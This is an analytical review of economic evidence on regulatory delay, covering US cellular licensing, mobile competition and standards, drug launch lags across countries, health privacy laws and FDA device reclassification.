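A delay can be expensive even if its effects eventually disappear. The best-known estimates concern the licensing of cellular service in the United States. According to Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the technology was ready in the early 1970s. AT&T, which had invented it, wanted to be the only operator in each city, while its would-be competitors wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to keep AT&T out. The FCC opened its inquiry in 1968 and changed its mind more than once before settling on two operators per city in the early 1980s.

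One licence went to the local telephone company. The FCC planned to award the other by comparing applicants' merits at hearings, which could take years. It encouraged applicants to form partnerships instead, and in smaller places it chose by lottery. Hausman puts the total delay at seven to ten years, and Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, counts more than a decade from the first proposals to a working service.

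Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley made the first estimate of the cost in 1991. It was more than $86 billion, according to *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, an article by Kwerel and Williams of the FCC's staff. Hausman's estimate was closer to $100 billion.

Such figures measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Hausman used prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. He estimated a price elasticity of 0.51, so a price 10 per cent higher went with about 5 per cent fewer subscribers. If demand follows a straight line, the surplus is a triangle, and its area is:

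surplus = spending / (2 × elasticity)

Americans spent about $24 billion a year on cellular service, so the annual surplus was about the same. With a curved demand line, Hausman estimated the surplus at $49.8 billion, with a standard error of $22.6 billion. On that curve some people would buy at any price, which would make the surplus infinite, so he counted only the gain since 1985.

He then asked what consumers lost in 1983 because they did not already have a ten-year-old cellular service. Assuming the prices and number of users of 1994, he estimated the loss at $49.8 billion. With prices 50 per cent higher, it fell to $33.5 billion, and if demand was also only half as great, to $16.7 billion. These figures are for the tenth year of the delay, and multiplying them by ten would give far too high a total because few people would have subscribed in the first years.

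When the paper appeared, Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, commented on its estimates, arguing that in an earlier decade phones would have cost far more than an extra 50 per cent. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. He also pointed out that the FCC's 1974 and 1975 decisions would have created a monopoly in each area. The delay gave Americans two competing networks, a benefit the estimates do not include.

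Ariel Pakes objected that the surplus depends on what people would have paid at prices nobody has observed. The calculation also omits any rise in the price of car phones and fixed lines, which the same companies sold, and the profits those companies lost. Even so, he found the lower estimates believable and called a loss of around $20 billion a year staggering.

The American delay did not leave the United States visibly behind other rich countries. By the end of 1996, about 16 per cent of Americans used a cellular phone, while high-income countries as a group had 10 subscriptions per 100 people. Comparisons between countries can miss the loss from such delays, because no country falls behind another if all regulators wait. Gruber and Verboven attribute the absence of cellular networks before about 1980 to regulatory delays in general.

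The FCC also delayed voicemail. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer it as part of its telephone service. The FCC refused because it feared that telephone customers would end up subsidising it, and the court that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering it at all. They launched it in 1990, which Hausman estimates was five to seven years late. He estimates that by 1994 voicemail was worth $1.27 billion a year to customers, with a range of $480 million to $2.1 billion. Rosston suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission in order to pressure the companies into opening their networks to competitors.

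Slow approval can also discourage companies from developing services at all. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* examines Indiana, where the state stopped limiting a telephone company to a fixed rate of return on its investment. The company then created new services at three times the old rate, and the expected wait for approval almost disappeared. In the study's simulation, customers would have got 12 times as many new services if the looser rules had applied throughout. The simulation covers only one company in one state, but it accounts for services that were never developed, which the cellular estimates leave out.

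### The number of networks

Gruber and Verboven found that mobile phones spread faster once a country had competing operators. The effect was larger for digital networks, perhaps because analogue ones had too little capacity to serve many more customers.

Most of the effect of competition came in the first year. When a second analogue operator joined a monopolist, the annual growth of z was 0.71 higher in that year but only 0.01 higher afterwards. While few people have phones, a rise of 0.71 means roughly twice as many subscribers at the end of the year as there would have been otherwise. This kind of competition makes adoption happen earlier, so a government that puts off the second licence mainly delays adoption further. The effect of a second digital operator stayed large after the first year, but the data covered few such years.

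Gruber and Verboven attribute the pattern to the trouble and expense of changing operators, which leads companies to compete hard for new customers while they build up their base and less afterwards. Incumbents also seem to have responded to new competitors before they arrived, since growth rose in the year before entry. But two operators did not always compete much. In Britain, nominal prices stayed the same while there were two operators and began to fall only when a third and a fourth entered in 1993 and 1994.

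Li and Lyons could examine markets with more networks because their data covered nearly the whole adoption curve in 29 OECD countries and China, from 1991 to 2006. Adoption grew faster in markets with two, three or five networks than under a monopoly, and fastest in those with five. Five networks added 6.5 percentage points a year to adoption when half the population had a phone, and 4.2 points when 20 or 80 per cent did.

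Five networks may not be the ideal number. Markets with four networks did not grow faster than monopolies by a statistically significant margin, and Li and Lyons say they have no convincing explanation for this. They also found no significant effect for six or seven networks, but nearly all of those observations came from the United States.

Countries might also have issued more licences because they expected fast growth. Li and Lyons found that population, income and the age of the market did not predict the number of networks. Luxembourg had at least two networks because the European Commission required it, while China still had only two in 2006. The number rose mainly with time and with the arrival of digital technology, which made room for more operators.

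The regulation of cellular prices in American states is harder to treat as an outside influence. *Lobbying and Regulation in a Political Economy* (Duso, 2001) finds that lobbying by companies affected which markets were regulated. It also finds that, after allowing for this, regulation did not significantly reduce prices. In Hausman's data, regulated cities had about 14 per cent fewer subscribers than unregulated cities with the same price, income, population and commuting time. Lobbying that affected where regulation applied would also have affected this comparison.

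### Private owners and independent regulators

Many governments sold their telephone companies in the 1990s, often at about the same time as they let in competitors and set up a regulator, so it is hard to tell which change sped up adoption.

Most early research concerned fixed lines. Li (2008) reviews that work in *Econometric Evidence on the Impacts of Privatization*, including papers by Li and Xu (2004) and Wallsten (2001 and 2004). The review reports broad agreement that competition was associated with more lines per head, lower prices and better service. The results for privatisation alone were less clear. Li and Xu, like Wallsten, had to measure competition indirectly, through developments in other parts of the telecom market, because few countries yet had several companies competing for fixed-line customers.

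Two University of East Anglia papers on mobile phones cover the same 30 countries and years but reach different conclusions about privatisation. Li found that privatisation without an independent regulator did little to increase the number of subscribers and was associated with slower network growth. Li and Lyons found that privatisation helped even without such a regulator, adding 2.2 percentage points a year when half the population had a phone, and that an independent regulator added a smaller amount. Together the two reforms had about the same effect as moving from one network to two.

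The difference must come from the methods, because the data largely overlap. Li estimated adoption together with prices and labour productivity in a system of three equations, while Li and Lyons used a single adoption equation that accounted for each country's earlier market structures. With only 30 countries, 14 of which privatised between 1996 and 1998, such choices can change the result. In both papers, a third competitor helps adoption more than a second, and an independent regulator does not harm adoption and probably helps it.

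### One standard or several

In the analogue period, mobile phones spread more slowly in countries where several incompatible systems competed. In their more detailed regressions, Gruber and Verboven found that annual growth was 6 to 7 per cent lower in these countries, which is consistent with a common standard improving compatibility and scale.

This result is fragile, however, because only 13 countries had competing analogue systems and the effect disappears in the flexible catch-up model. The 2002 convergence date and the benefit of a single standard therefore come from different versions of the analysis. The estimates for digital systems were in the same direction, but they were too imprecise to be conclusive because only eight countries allowed competition between systems.

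Li and Lyons, with nine more years of data, found a clearer effect. Moving from three equally common technologies to one sped up adoption about as much as introducing digital technology did, or as moving from one network to five.

The main examples are Europe, which mandated GSM, and the United States, which still used three digital systems at the end of the 1990s. In 1996 the United States had more mobile subscriptions per person than the high-income average. By 2019 it had 105 per 100 people, compared with 126 for high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in the United States*.

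GSM may not explain the whole reversal, because Europe differed in other ways. The European Commission also required every member state to license at least two networks and protected new entrants from unfair practices by incumbents. Li and Lyons note that demand also depends on how operators split the cost of a call between the caller and the recipient, which their study does not measure.

The United States had more than one subscription per person, so it had recovered from any slowdown its competing standards had caused. Its lower total may mean only that fewer Americans have a second subscription. The lack of a common standard seems to have slowed the spread of basic mobile phone access without lowering its final level.

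Adoption figures for second-generation phones also leave out a benefit of competition between systems. CDMA, one of the competing American systems, became the basis for the third generation, including the UMTS networks that Europe adopted. Gruber and Verboven cite the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, who suggest that competition may have slowed the spread of second-generation phones while giving CDMA a chance to develop. If so, the GSM mandate sped up adoption in Europe partly because other countries continued to experiment.

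### Liberalisation through new rules

Opening telecom markets to competition often required more regulation, so the evidence on competition is not simply a case for less of it. In Sweden, anyone could in theory set up a mobile network, but the state company, Televerket, had a near-monopoly because it controlled both the frequencies and the connections to other networks. Li and Lyons describe how the government changed this in 1992 by creating a licensing system under an independent regulator. An index that counted licence requirements would have shown Sweden becoming stricter.

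The stated purpose of the American Telecommunications Act of 1996 was deregulation, but it led the FCC to order local telephone companies to let competitors use parts of their networks at cost-based prices. The former AT&T local companies also had to meet a 14-point checklist before they could sell long-distance calls in their own regions.

Hausman, who had testified for the local companies, predicted that these access rules would hold back investment in new services, including fibre networks for fast internet. Suppose half of all new services fail and earn nothing, while the other half earn three times their cost. On average, a company gets back 1.5 times what it spends. If competitors can buy the successful services at cost, the company gets back only half of what it spends and has no reason to invest.

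Rosston replied that regulators could allow for this risk when they set the price, through faster depreciation or a higher return on capital, or could exempt new services from the access rules for some years. Pakes thought Hausman was probably right about the direction of the effect but had not shown its size. Pakes also thought the rules would do less damage where independent equipment makers invented the new technology, because those companies could still set their own prices.

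None of the three had data on broadband adoption, but their exchange shows what a test would have to measure. Access rules should bring more competitors and lower prices on existing networks, which speeds up adoption. If the rules also discourage companies from building better networks, the loss appears years later, when people can't buy the connections those networks would have provided. A study that ends soon after the rule takes effect would miss that loss and measure only the early gain.

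## Launch dates of new medicines under different approval regimes

A drug company needs a separate approval for each new medicine in almost every country where it wants to sell it, so researchers can follow the same product through many regulators and compare the dates. Medicines are the main example of premarket approval, which governments also require for some medical devices and politicians have proposed for AI models.

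### The parts of a launch lag

A company tests a new substance on animals and then on people, and sends the results to a regulator. The regulator's staff judge whether the medicine is safe and works, then approve it, refuse it or ask for more evidence. In most rich countries outside the United States, another public body compares the medicine with existing treatments, and the health system uses the comparison to negotiate a price. Until the health system agrees to pay, many patients cannot get the medicine, even though it is already legal to sell.

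The launch lag, the time between a medicine's first launch anywhere and its launch in a given country, therefore has three parts. The submission delay is the time between the company's first application to any regulator and its application to this one. The review time is how long the regulator takes to decide. Then comes the wait for a price and for reimbursement. For the gap between two countries' approval dates, the arithmetic is:

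approval gap = submission delay + review time here − review time there

Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs*, give averages for 189 foreign medicines that went through China's priority review. Companies applied in China 1,285 days after applying in the United States. Review took 380 days in China and 279 in the United States. Chinese approval therefore came 1,386 days after American approval, and the slower Chinese review accounted for only 101 of those days.

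The average lag excludes medicines that never reach a country. *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* (2024) therefore distinguishes whether a medicine arrives (the absolute lag) from how long patients wait for it (the relative lag). A country can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

### Proof of efficacy in the United States

American law had required a safety review since 1938. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to a new medicine, and if it did nothing the company could start selling. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Britain and other countries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes the main changes. Companies now had to prove that a medicine was effective as well as safe. They had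 to submit results from animal tests and a research plan before testing it on people, and they had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. The FDA also gained control over advertising claims. Based on crude data, the average review took seven months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967.

Companies introduced 233 new medicines in the United States between 1957 and 1961, but only 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the 1962 amendments' effect in 1973. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he modelled how the number of new medicines depended on measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He used the model to forecast how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall to them. *The Drug Regulation Act*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours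 less regulation, summarises his 1974 book as finding that the amendments reduced the number of new medicines by 60 per cent and delayed the rest by two years or more. The fall from 233 to 93 is also 60 per cent, so this estimate implies that the amendments caused all of it.

Grabowski and colleagues object that several other things changed at about the same time. Thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law. Safety testing was becoming more thorough and more expensive, and companies may have made the easier discoveries in the 1950s.

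The FDA at first replied that the missing medicines were of little value. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of important new medicines had hardly changed in 22 years. Most of the evidence was against him. Experts did not agree on which medicines were important, but most academic lists showed a decline in their number. Peltzman found that expert panels judged fewer than 10 per cent of new medicines ineffective, both before and after 1962.

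Sales figures also count against Schmidt's claim. If the law had kept out only marginal products, the average new medicine should have sold better afterwards. But new medicines' share of all prescription drug sales fell from 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent, a slightly faster fall than in the number of new medicines. The average new medicine had about 0.09 per cent of the market before the law and 0.07 per cent a decade later. This evidence is not conclusive, because sales depend on advertising as well as medical value.

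### The lag behind Britain

Britain can be compared with the United States because its companies and doctors had the same scientific knowledge and the same memory of thalidomide. It introduced a safety review in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new medicines each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this figure fell to about a sixth of its starting level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as the British one, the American law roughly halved the number of new medicines per research dollar. Their regressions imply that the law raised the cost of a new medicine by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which is more than a third of the total increase.

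Britain's own change of law fits this result. In 1970–74, British output per dollar was 58 per cent lower than in 1966–70, while American output was 26 per cent lower. The main weakness of the comparison is that the British figures begin in 1960, so nobody can check whether the two countries had been moving in parallel. American rules also affected British companies that hoped to sell in the United States, which would make the estimated effect of the law too small.

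The clearest consequence for patients was a longer wait for new medicines. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared launches from 1962 to 1971. Of the medicines that reached both countries on different dates, about twice as many reached Britain first. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Heart medicines had one of the largest lags. According to *Rx more regulation or better therapies*, a 1979 magazine article critical of the FDA and now in the Cato Institute's online archive, the FDA approved no new medicine for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

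The lag then stayed about the same for years, as it would under a pure delay. *The drug lag* (1989) puts it at 1.9 years for both 1978–82 and 1983–87. The imbalance in medicines available in only one country was much smaller by then, with 70 only in Britain and 54 only in the United States between 1977 and 1987. Britain's stricter law of 1971 may explain some of this convergence. When every country requires the same trials, the lag between them can shrink even though patients everywhere wait longer. Comparisons between countries can miss that wait, as they missed the cost of late mobile licences.

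American drug companies had usually launched their discoveries at home first, but after 1962 a growing share went on sale earlier in Britain, or only there, according to Grabowski and colleagues. By the 1970s they were also doing much more of their research abroad. That shift is consistent with regulation driving producers away, though the companies had other reasons to expand overseas.

### User fees and the cost of a mistake

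In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, which for most new medicines now mean a decision within six to ten months. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fees, mostly in the first five years. Companies still had to prove efficacy, so much of the earlier delay had come from too few staff and no deadline.

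Faster review brings forward the harm from bad medicines as well as the benefit of good ones. Philipson and co-authors estimated in 2008 that the fees had produced a combined net gain of $14 billion to $31 billion for patients and companies. They counted the harm from medicines that the FDA later withdrew using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the agency, and such reports miss most cases.

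Estimates of how many people died from taking the painkiller Vioxx differ widely depending on the method. Merck launched the drug in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after researchers had linked it to heart attacks. Philipson and co-authors used the reports to estimate 1,349 deaths. Graham and co-authors had instead compared the medical records of Vioxx patients with those of people on similar painkillers, and their results imply between about 39,000 and 62,000 deaths in the United States. An FDA official objected that this estimate came from a model built on assumptions.

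Suppose that each death took away 16.2 years of life, as Philipson and co-authors assumed, and that a year of life is worth $100,000. With future years discounted at 9 per cent, the lower estimate of deaths amounts to a loss of $32 billion. Vioxx alone would then have cancelled out the highest estimate of the fees' total benefits. But this calculation attributes all the deaths to the fees, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Its risks may have become visible only once millions of people were taking it.

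Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems after launch, and Olson linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects. If the speed caused these problems, longer reviews prevent some harm. The value of speed also depends on the product. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

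### Late applications and slow reviews

Companies now usually seek approval for new medicines in the United States first. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) tracked the 241 new medicines that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018 through five agencies until the end of 2022. Companies submitted 70 per cent of them to the FDA first.

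| Regulator | Share of the 241 medicines submitted | Median submission delay (months) | Median review time (months) | Median gap after FDA approval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 0 | 9.6 | – |
| European Union | 85% | 0.6 | 14.1 | 5.2 |
| Canada | 71% | 7.9 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Japan | 49% | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Australia | 63% | 18.5 | 11.6 | 11.9 |

Review times differ by less than five months between the fastest and slowest agencies, while submission delays differ by a year and a half. Slower review explains about two months of Canada's gap with the United States, and later submission explains the other eight. Japan reviews faster than the United States, so its whole gap comes from later submission. Europe's gap comes mostly from slower review, because companies apply there almost as early as in the United States but the review takes four and a half months longer.

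The figure for the Australian delay is probably too high. Adding the parts together gives a gap of about 20 months after FDA approval, but the observed median is 11.9 months. Submission dates were missing for 71 of the 151 medicines, and the other 80 seem to have been slower than average.

Regulators rarely refused a medicine. The share that they reviewed but did not approve was 2 per cent or less everywhere. For most of the medicines that Japan, Australia and Canada lacked, nobody had applied for approval.

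Many of them were also of limited value, so the argument that the FDA made in the 1970s applies better to today's gaps than it did to America's. Papanicolas and colleagues counted a medicine as valuable if Canadian, French or German authorities rated its benefit over existing treatments as moderate or greater. In Canada, companies submitted 94 per cent of the valuable medicines and 63 per cent of the others. The median delay there was 5.8 months for valuable medicines and 14.8 months for the rest. In Australia, the median delays were 8.1 and 24.3 months. In Japan, valuable medicines came no sooner than others.

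Companies also applied earlier where the market was larger and for medicines with a higher launch price, though Papanicolas and colleagues do not claim that these associations are causal. Among medicines submitted to the FDA first, price on its own had no clear link with the delay. Companies can set their own price at launch in the United States, whereas the other countries weigh benefit or cost-effectiveness first, which may discourage applications for medicines that offer little added benefit.

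The regulator's procedures can affect the submission date too. *FDA first to global follow-on* (2026) covers cancer medicines that the FDA had approved through an expedited route. Companies had applied to the European agency a median of 27 days after their American application for medicines it also expedited, compared with 521 days for those it reviewed under its standard procedure. Companies may have waited because the European agency wanted fuller evidence, in which case regulation caused part of the submission delay.

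### Market size, patents and price controls

*Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, tracks the launch of 642 medicines in up to 76 countries, rich and poor, from 1983 to 2002. It defines a launch as the first sale of the active ingredient, including by a generic manufacturer. Even after ten years, companies had made only 41 per cent of the possible launches. The cholesterol medicine lovastatin reached Egypt twelve years after its American approval, and many other medicines were never launched outside a handful of wealthy countries.

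Cockburn and colleagues explain this with a simple model of entry. A company has already paid for its research, so it compares the profit it expects in a new country with the cost of getting in. That cost includes local approval, distribution and informing doctors. Patent protection runs out while the company waits, which leaves less time to recover the cost. The chance of a launch should therefore fall as a medicine ages. They estimated that chance in the form:

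h(t) = α × t^(α−1) × e^(xβ)

Here h(t) is the launch rate, t years after a medicine's first launch worldwide, among medicines the country does not yet have. xβ is the combined effect of the country's policies, income and other characteristics. The rate falls over time if α is below 1, and the estimate was 0.61. After ten years, the rate is about 40 per cent of what it was after one year. Hybrid corn spread faster once some farmers had it, but a medicine becomes less likely to launch in a country the longer it goes without launching there, so a delay can become a lasting gap in availability.

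The simulations estimate how many years it takes for a country to have a quarter of new medicines. The "adjusted" column comes from a version meant to account for why countries chose their policies.

| Policy | All countries | All countries, adjusted | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patents, no price controls | 4.6 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Long product patents only | 3.2 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
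| Price controls only | 6.0 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 3.4 |

The gap in launch dates between rich and poor countries is larger than most of the policy effects. Among countries without patents or price controls, new medicines launch more than six years later in poor countries than in rich ones. Price controls delay launch by an average of 1.3 years in the simple estimate and 5.7 years in the adjusted one.

The larger figure may be unreliable because it depends on the assumption that political features of a country, such as whether its government leans left or right, affect drug launches only through patents and price controls. These features may also influence health spending or the drug regulator. When Cockburn and colleagues looked only at changes within countries over time, the effect of price controls was just slightly larger than in the simple version of the analysis. Part of the research funding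 also came from the foundation of the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association whose members have an interest in strong patents.

The study uses the general quality of each country's bureaucracy in place of a direct measure of how strict its drug regulator was, on the assumption that better officials would be more likely to block weak products. An increase of one standard deviation in bureaucratic quality was associated with launch lags that were 3 per cent longer for medicines the FDA had approved and almost 50 per cent longer for those it had not. Competent review therefore seems to delay good medicines very little.

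Patents and free pricing bring medicines to a country earlier, but they also raise prices, so fewer people may be able to afford them. An early launch date also doesn't show how widely a medicine is used. Neither result is therefore an argument for abolishing price controls. Price rules can also affect launches in other countries. Cockburn and colleagues cite a finding by the economist Margaret Kyle that companies were less likely to launch in a high-price country once they had launched in a low-price one. Some governments set prices by looking at what other countries pay, so a company may hold a medicine back from a low-price country to protect its price elsewhere.

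Countries can speed up launches without raising prices by reducing the cost of entry. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that they could do this by recognising each other's trials and approvals.

### What happened when China relaxed its rules

China tried part of this idea. Before its reforms, a foreign company had to run a separate trial in China before it could apply. (The FDA had long insisted on American trials in a similar way.) The application then waited an average of 12.3 months for the understaffed agency to start reviewing it. The government began overhauling the system in 2015 and introduced priority review in 2016. Besides moving valuable medicines up the queue, the programme at first let companies rely entirely on foreign trials for rare diseases and get conditional approval on early evidence for life-threatening ones.

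Zhu and Zhang used difference-in-differences to compare medicines with and without priority review, before and after the programme began. They estimate that the programme shortened the lag behind the United States by 1,157 days, of which 1,037 came from earlier submission. A change in what the regulator demanded therefore seems to have mainly affected when companies submitted, which looks like their own choice. So the long submission delays in Canada or Australia do not prove that regulation is harmless there.

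The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from about one month to more than six years. No medicine had priority review before the programme existed, so Zhu and Zhang had to match older medicines to later ones that did or didn't have it. They found only 20 that resembled just the priority group and 16 that resembled just the other group. Another 30 resembled both, and they assigned these to a group at random.

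*Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports that China's regulator approved 82 foreign medicines in the eight years up to 2017 and 279 in the eight years after.

| Median for foreign medicines in China | 2010–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after American approval | 1,442 days | 1,188 days |
| Review time | 532 days | 427 days |
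| Wait from approval to public reimbursement | 2,297 days | 743 days |

The approval gap shrank by only eight months, but this may understate the benefit of the reform because many of the approvals after 2017 were for medicines that had been on sale abroad for years. A medicine that arrives ten years late raises the median lag, even though patients are better off than if it had never arrived. The median gap was 738 days for medicines that companies had tested in international trials with Chinese patients, and 2,066 days where a company had to run an additional trial in China. Companies with a strong interest in China probably included Chinese patients in international trials more often, so the trials may not explain the whole difference.

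The wait for reimbursement fell by more than four years, far more than the approval gap did. This wait had been the longest part of the process before the reforms, and a study of approval dates alone would have missed it. The government now updates its list of reimbursed medicines and negotiates prices every year.

Drugs for rare diseases had the longest waits. *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval* (2025) reports that the median lag between FDA and Chinese approval was 32.3 years for products the FDA approved in 1983–87 and 1.4 years for those it approved in 2018–22. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because a product that the FDA approved in 2020 could enter the data only if China approved it by 2022. A lag of 32 years means that the older products typically reached China between about 2015 and 2020, just as the rules changed. During the three decades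 before that, their absence from China would have looked permanent.

### Medicines that never reach Japan

Japan began its reforms earlier, in the late 2000s, when its health ministry started encouraging companies to include Japanese patients in international trials and the government expanded the drug regulator. *Evaluation of drug lag and drug loss in Japan* (2025) credits better trial systems and the larger regulator with narrowing the gap with the United States in cancer medicines. Japan's reviews are now the fastest of the five that Papanicolas and colleagues compared.

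*Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* (2026) found that the median wait for children's cancer medicines to reach Japan after American approval fell from 48.9 months for medicines from before 2017 to 21.1 months for later ones. Both figures cover only medicines that reached Japan. Recent medicines that will take years to arrive are not yet counted, so the true fall is probably smaller.

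When the same study includes medicines that have not arrived, approvals almost stop about two years after the American date, and a substantial share of the medicines remain unavailable. Researchers call this "drug loss", and it also appears in the figures of Papanicolas and colleagues. By the end of 2022, companies had applied to sell only 49 per cent of the 241 medicines in Japan, although all had first been approved in the United States or Europe at least four years earlier. Even among the valuable medicines, more than a quarter had no application.

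Faster review does not help if no company applies for approval. *Evaluation of drug lag and drug loss in Japan* attributes the country's delayed and missing medicines to a lack of companies willing to develop them there. A strong domestic industry does not guarantee early access either. *The Current Landscape of Antibiotic Use and Antimicrobial Resistance in Japan* (2025) cites delafloxacin, an antibiotic that originated at the Japanese company Wakunaga. American regulators approved it in 2017 and European ones in 2019, but Japan had still not approved it in 2025. Cefiderocol, which the Japanese company Shionogi discovered with GSK, won American approval in 2019 but did not reach Japanese patients until late 2023.

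## Studies of single rule changes in health data, medical devices, apps and pollution

Countries where new medicines arrive late differ from the United States in market size, prices and much else besides their approval rules, so some researchers have looked for natural experiments involving a single rule. The strength of the evidence from these studies depends on the comparison group, and nobody has found a good one for the GDPR, one of the most important rules.

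### Privacy laws and electronic medical records

Electronic medical records let hospitals keep patients' histories on computers and send them to one another. The technology dates from the 1970s, but by 2005 only 41 per cent of American hospitals had a basic system. Miller and Tucker examined whether state privacy laws were part of the reason in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2008). By 2002 about half of the states had laws that stopped hospitals from disclosing patients' information to outsiders without their permission. Such laws might speed up adoption by reassuring patients, or slow it by making records harder to share.

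The study compared about 2,900 hospitals in states with and without these privacy laws. Its published version found that the laws reduced adoption by 11 per cent per three-year period and 24 per cent overall, according to *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* (2009), a press release from INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal. With a 24 per cent reduction, if 50 of every 100 hospitals would have had a system without the laws, 38 would have one with them.

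Miller and Tucker attribute the fall to the lost benefit of exchanging records. An emergency doctor can look up an unconscious patient's allergies only if the hospital that holds the record is able and allowed to send it. In states without a privacy law, each additional hospital with a system made another hospital in the area about 7 per cent more likely to adopt one. They found no such effect in states with a law, where hospitals also paid less attention to whether their software would work with their neighbours'.

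The main doubt is how Miller and Tucker dealt with policy endogeneity. In the 2008 draft, a simple comparison shows that hospitals in states with privacy laws were slightly more likely to have electronic records. Miller and Tucker thought this misleading, because well-off and well-educated patients might both demand privacy laws and use hospitals that invest in computers. They therefore used only the differences in law that they could predict from people's taste for privacy. They measured this taste by the share of residents on a national list that blocks telemarketing calls and by the state's resistance to federal identity-card rules.

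With this method the estimated effect became negative, but it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The measures were also weak predictors of the laws, which can make the estimate unreliable. A standard test of their strength gave a value of about 3, and economists usually want at least 10.

As a check, Miller and Tucker applied the same method to monitoring systems for intensive care, whose data hospitals rarely share. Privacy laws should not affect these systems. The estimate was not significant, but it was negative, about half as large as the one for medical records, and too imprecise to rule out an equal effect. The evidence on exchange between neighbouring hospitals is stronger, partly because the result also appears when they allow for permanent differences between states.

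### Consent rules combined with incentives

If privacy laws take away the benefit of sharing records, they should harm health information exchanges most. These are the networks that hospitals and doctors in an area use to send each other records. A private survey in 2006 counted more than 165 such projects in the United States, of which only 26 were fully operational.

Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, studied these exchanges and reached a different conclusion. They used half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009 to compare how likely local health care markets were to have a planned or working exchange under different kinds of state law. Among states with laws on exchanges, only those that combined incentives with a patient consent requirement saw a net rise in working exchanges, according to a University of Michigan summary.

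Julia Adler-Milstein, one of the researchers, named cost and patient privacy as two of the biggest barriers to an exchange. Incentives can help with cost, but patients and doctors may still object to sharing data until the law gives patients a say. On this reading, the consent rule helped the incentives work.

The two studies measure different things, so they are easier to reconcile than they seem. Miller and Tucker looked at whether a hospital bought a system, and they classed each state as either having a privacy law or not. That puts Florida, where staff treating a patient could see the record without written consent, in the same group as New Hampshire, which required written consent for nearly every release. Alessandro Acquisti argues in a Carnegie Mellon University summary that this yes-or-no classification is too coarse, because privacy rules take many forms and affect adoption differently.

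But states also chose their own packages of rules. A state ready to support exchanges and negotiate consent rules for them probably already had keen hospitals and officials, and might have got more exchanges under any law. The result also does not show that a consent rule would help without incentives. A privacy restriction on its own probably slowed the spread of electronic records, though by an uncertain amount, while a privacy rule within a programme to promote sharing may have helped.

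### Lighter review for medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. For Class III, the riskiest, a company generally needs clinical evidence before it can sell the product. For Class II, it usually has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and for Class I, it generally only has to register its factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average reported cost of the process was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

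Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, examined what happened when the FDA moved a type of device to a lower class. The FDA moved twelve types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses in 1994. Rogers compared them with three groups: types with similar numbers of patents and applications beforehand, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified later. A second analysis covered moves from Class II to Class I. The reclassified types and the preferred comparison group had followed similar trends before the change.

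| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 140% or more, depending on the comparison group | Up 62%, but not significant against the preferred group |
| New firms | Up 600% (first-time applicants to the FDA) | Up 72% (firms filing patents) |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Reports of serious harm | No significant change | Down |

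The 600 per cent rise starts from a very low base. A typical device type attracted one new company per decade before the change and about seven per decade afterwards.

Applications to the FDA jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, while patents rose gradually and stayed higher. The jump suggests that the old rules were delaying products that companies had already finished, some of them perhaps on sale in Europe. The slow rise in patents suggests that strict review had also kept companies from inventing some devices at all. A study of how fast hospitals adopt existing devices would not count the ones that were never invented.

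Rogers left out the cases in which manufacturers had asked for reclassification. Patents in those cases jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large. Companies presumably ask for lighter rules where they already expect to sell more, so including these cases would have exaggerated the rule's effect.

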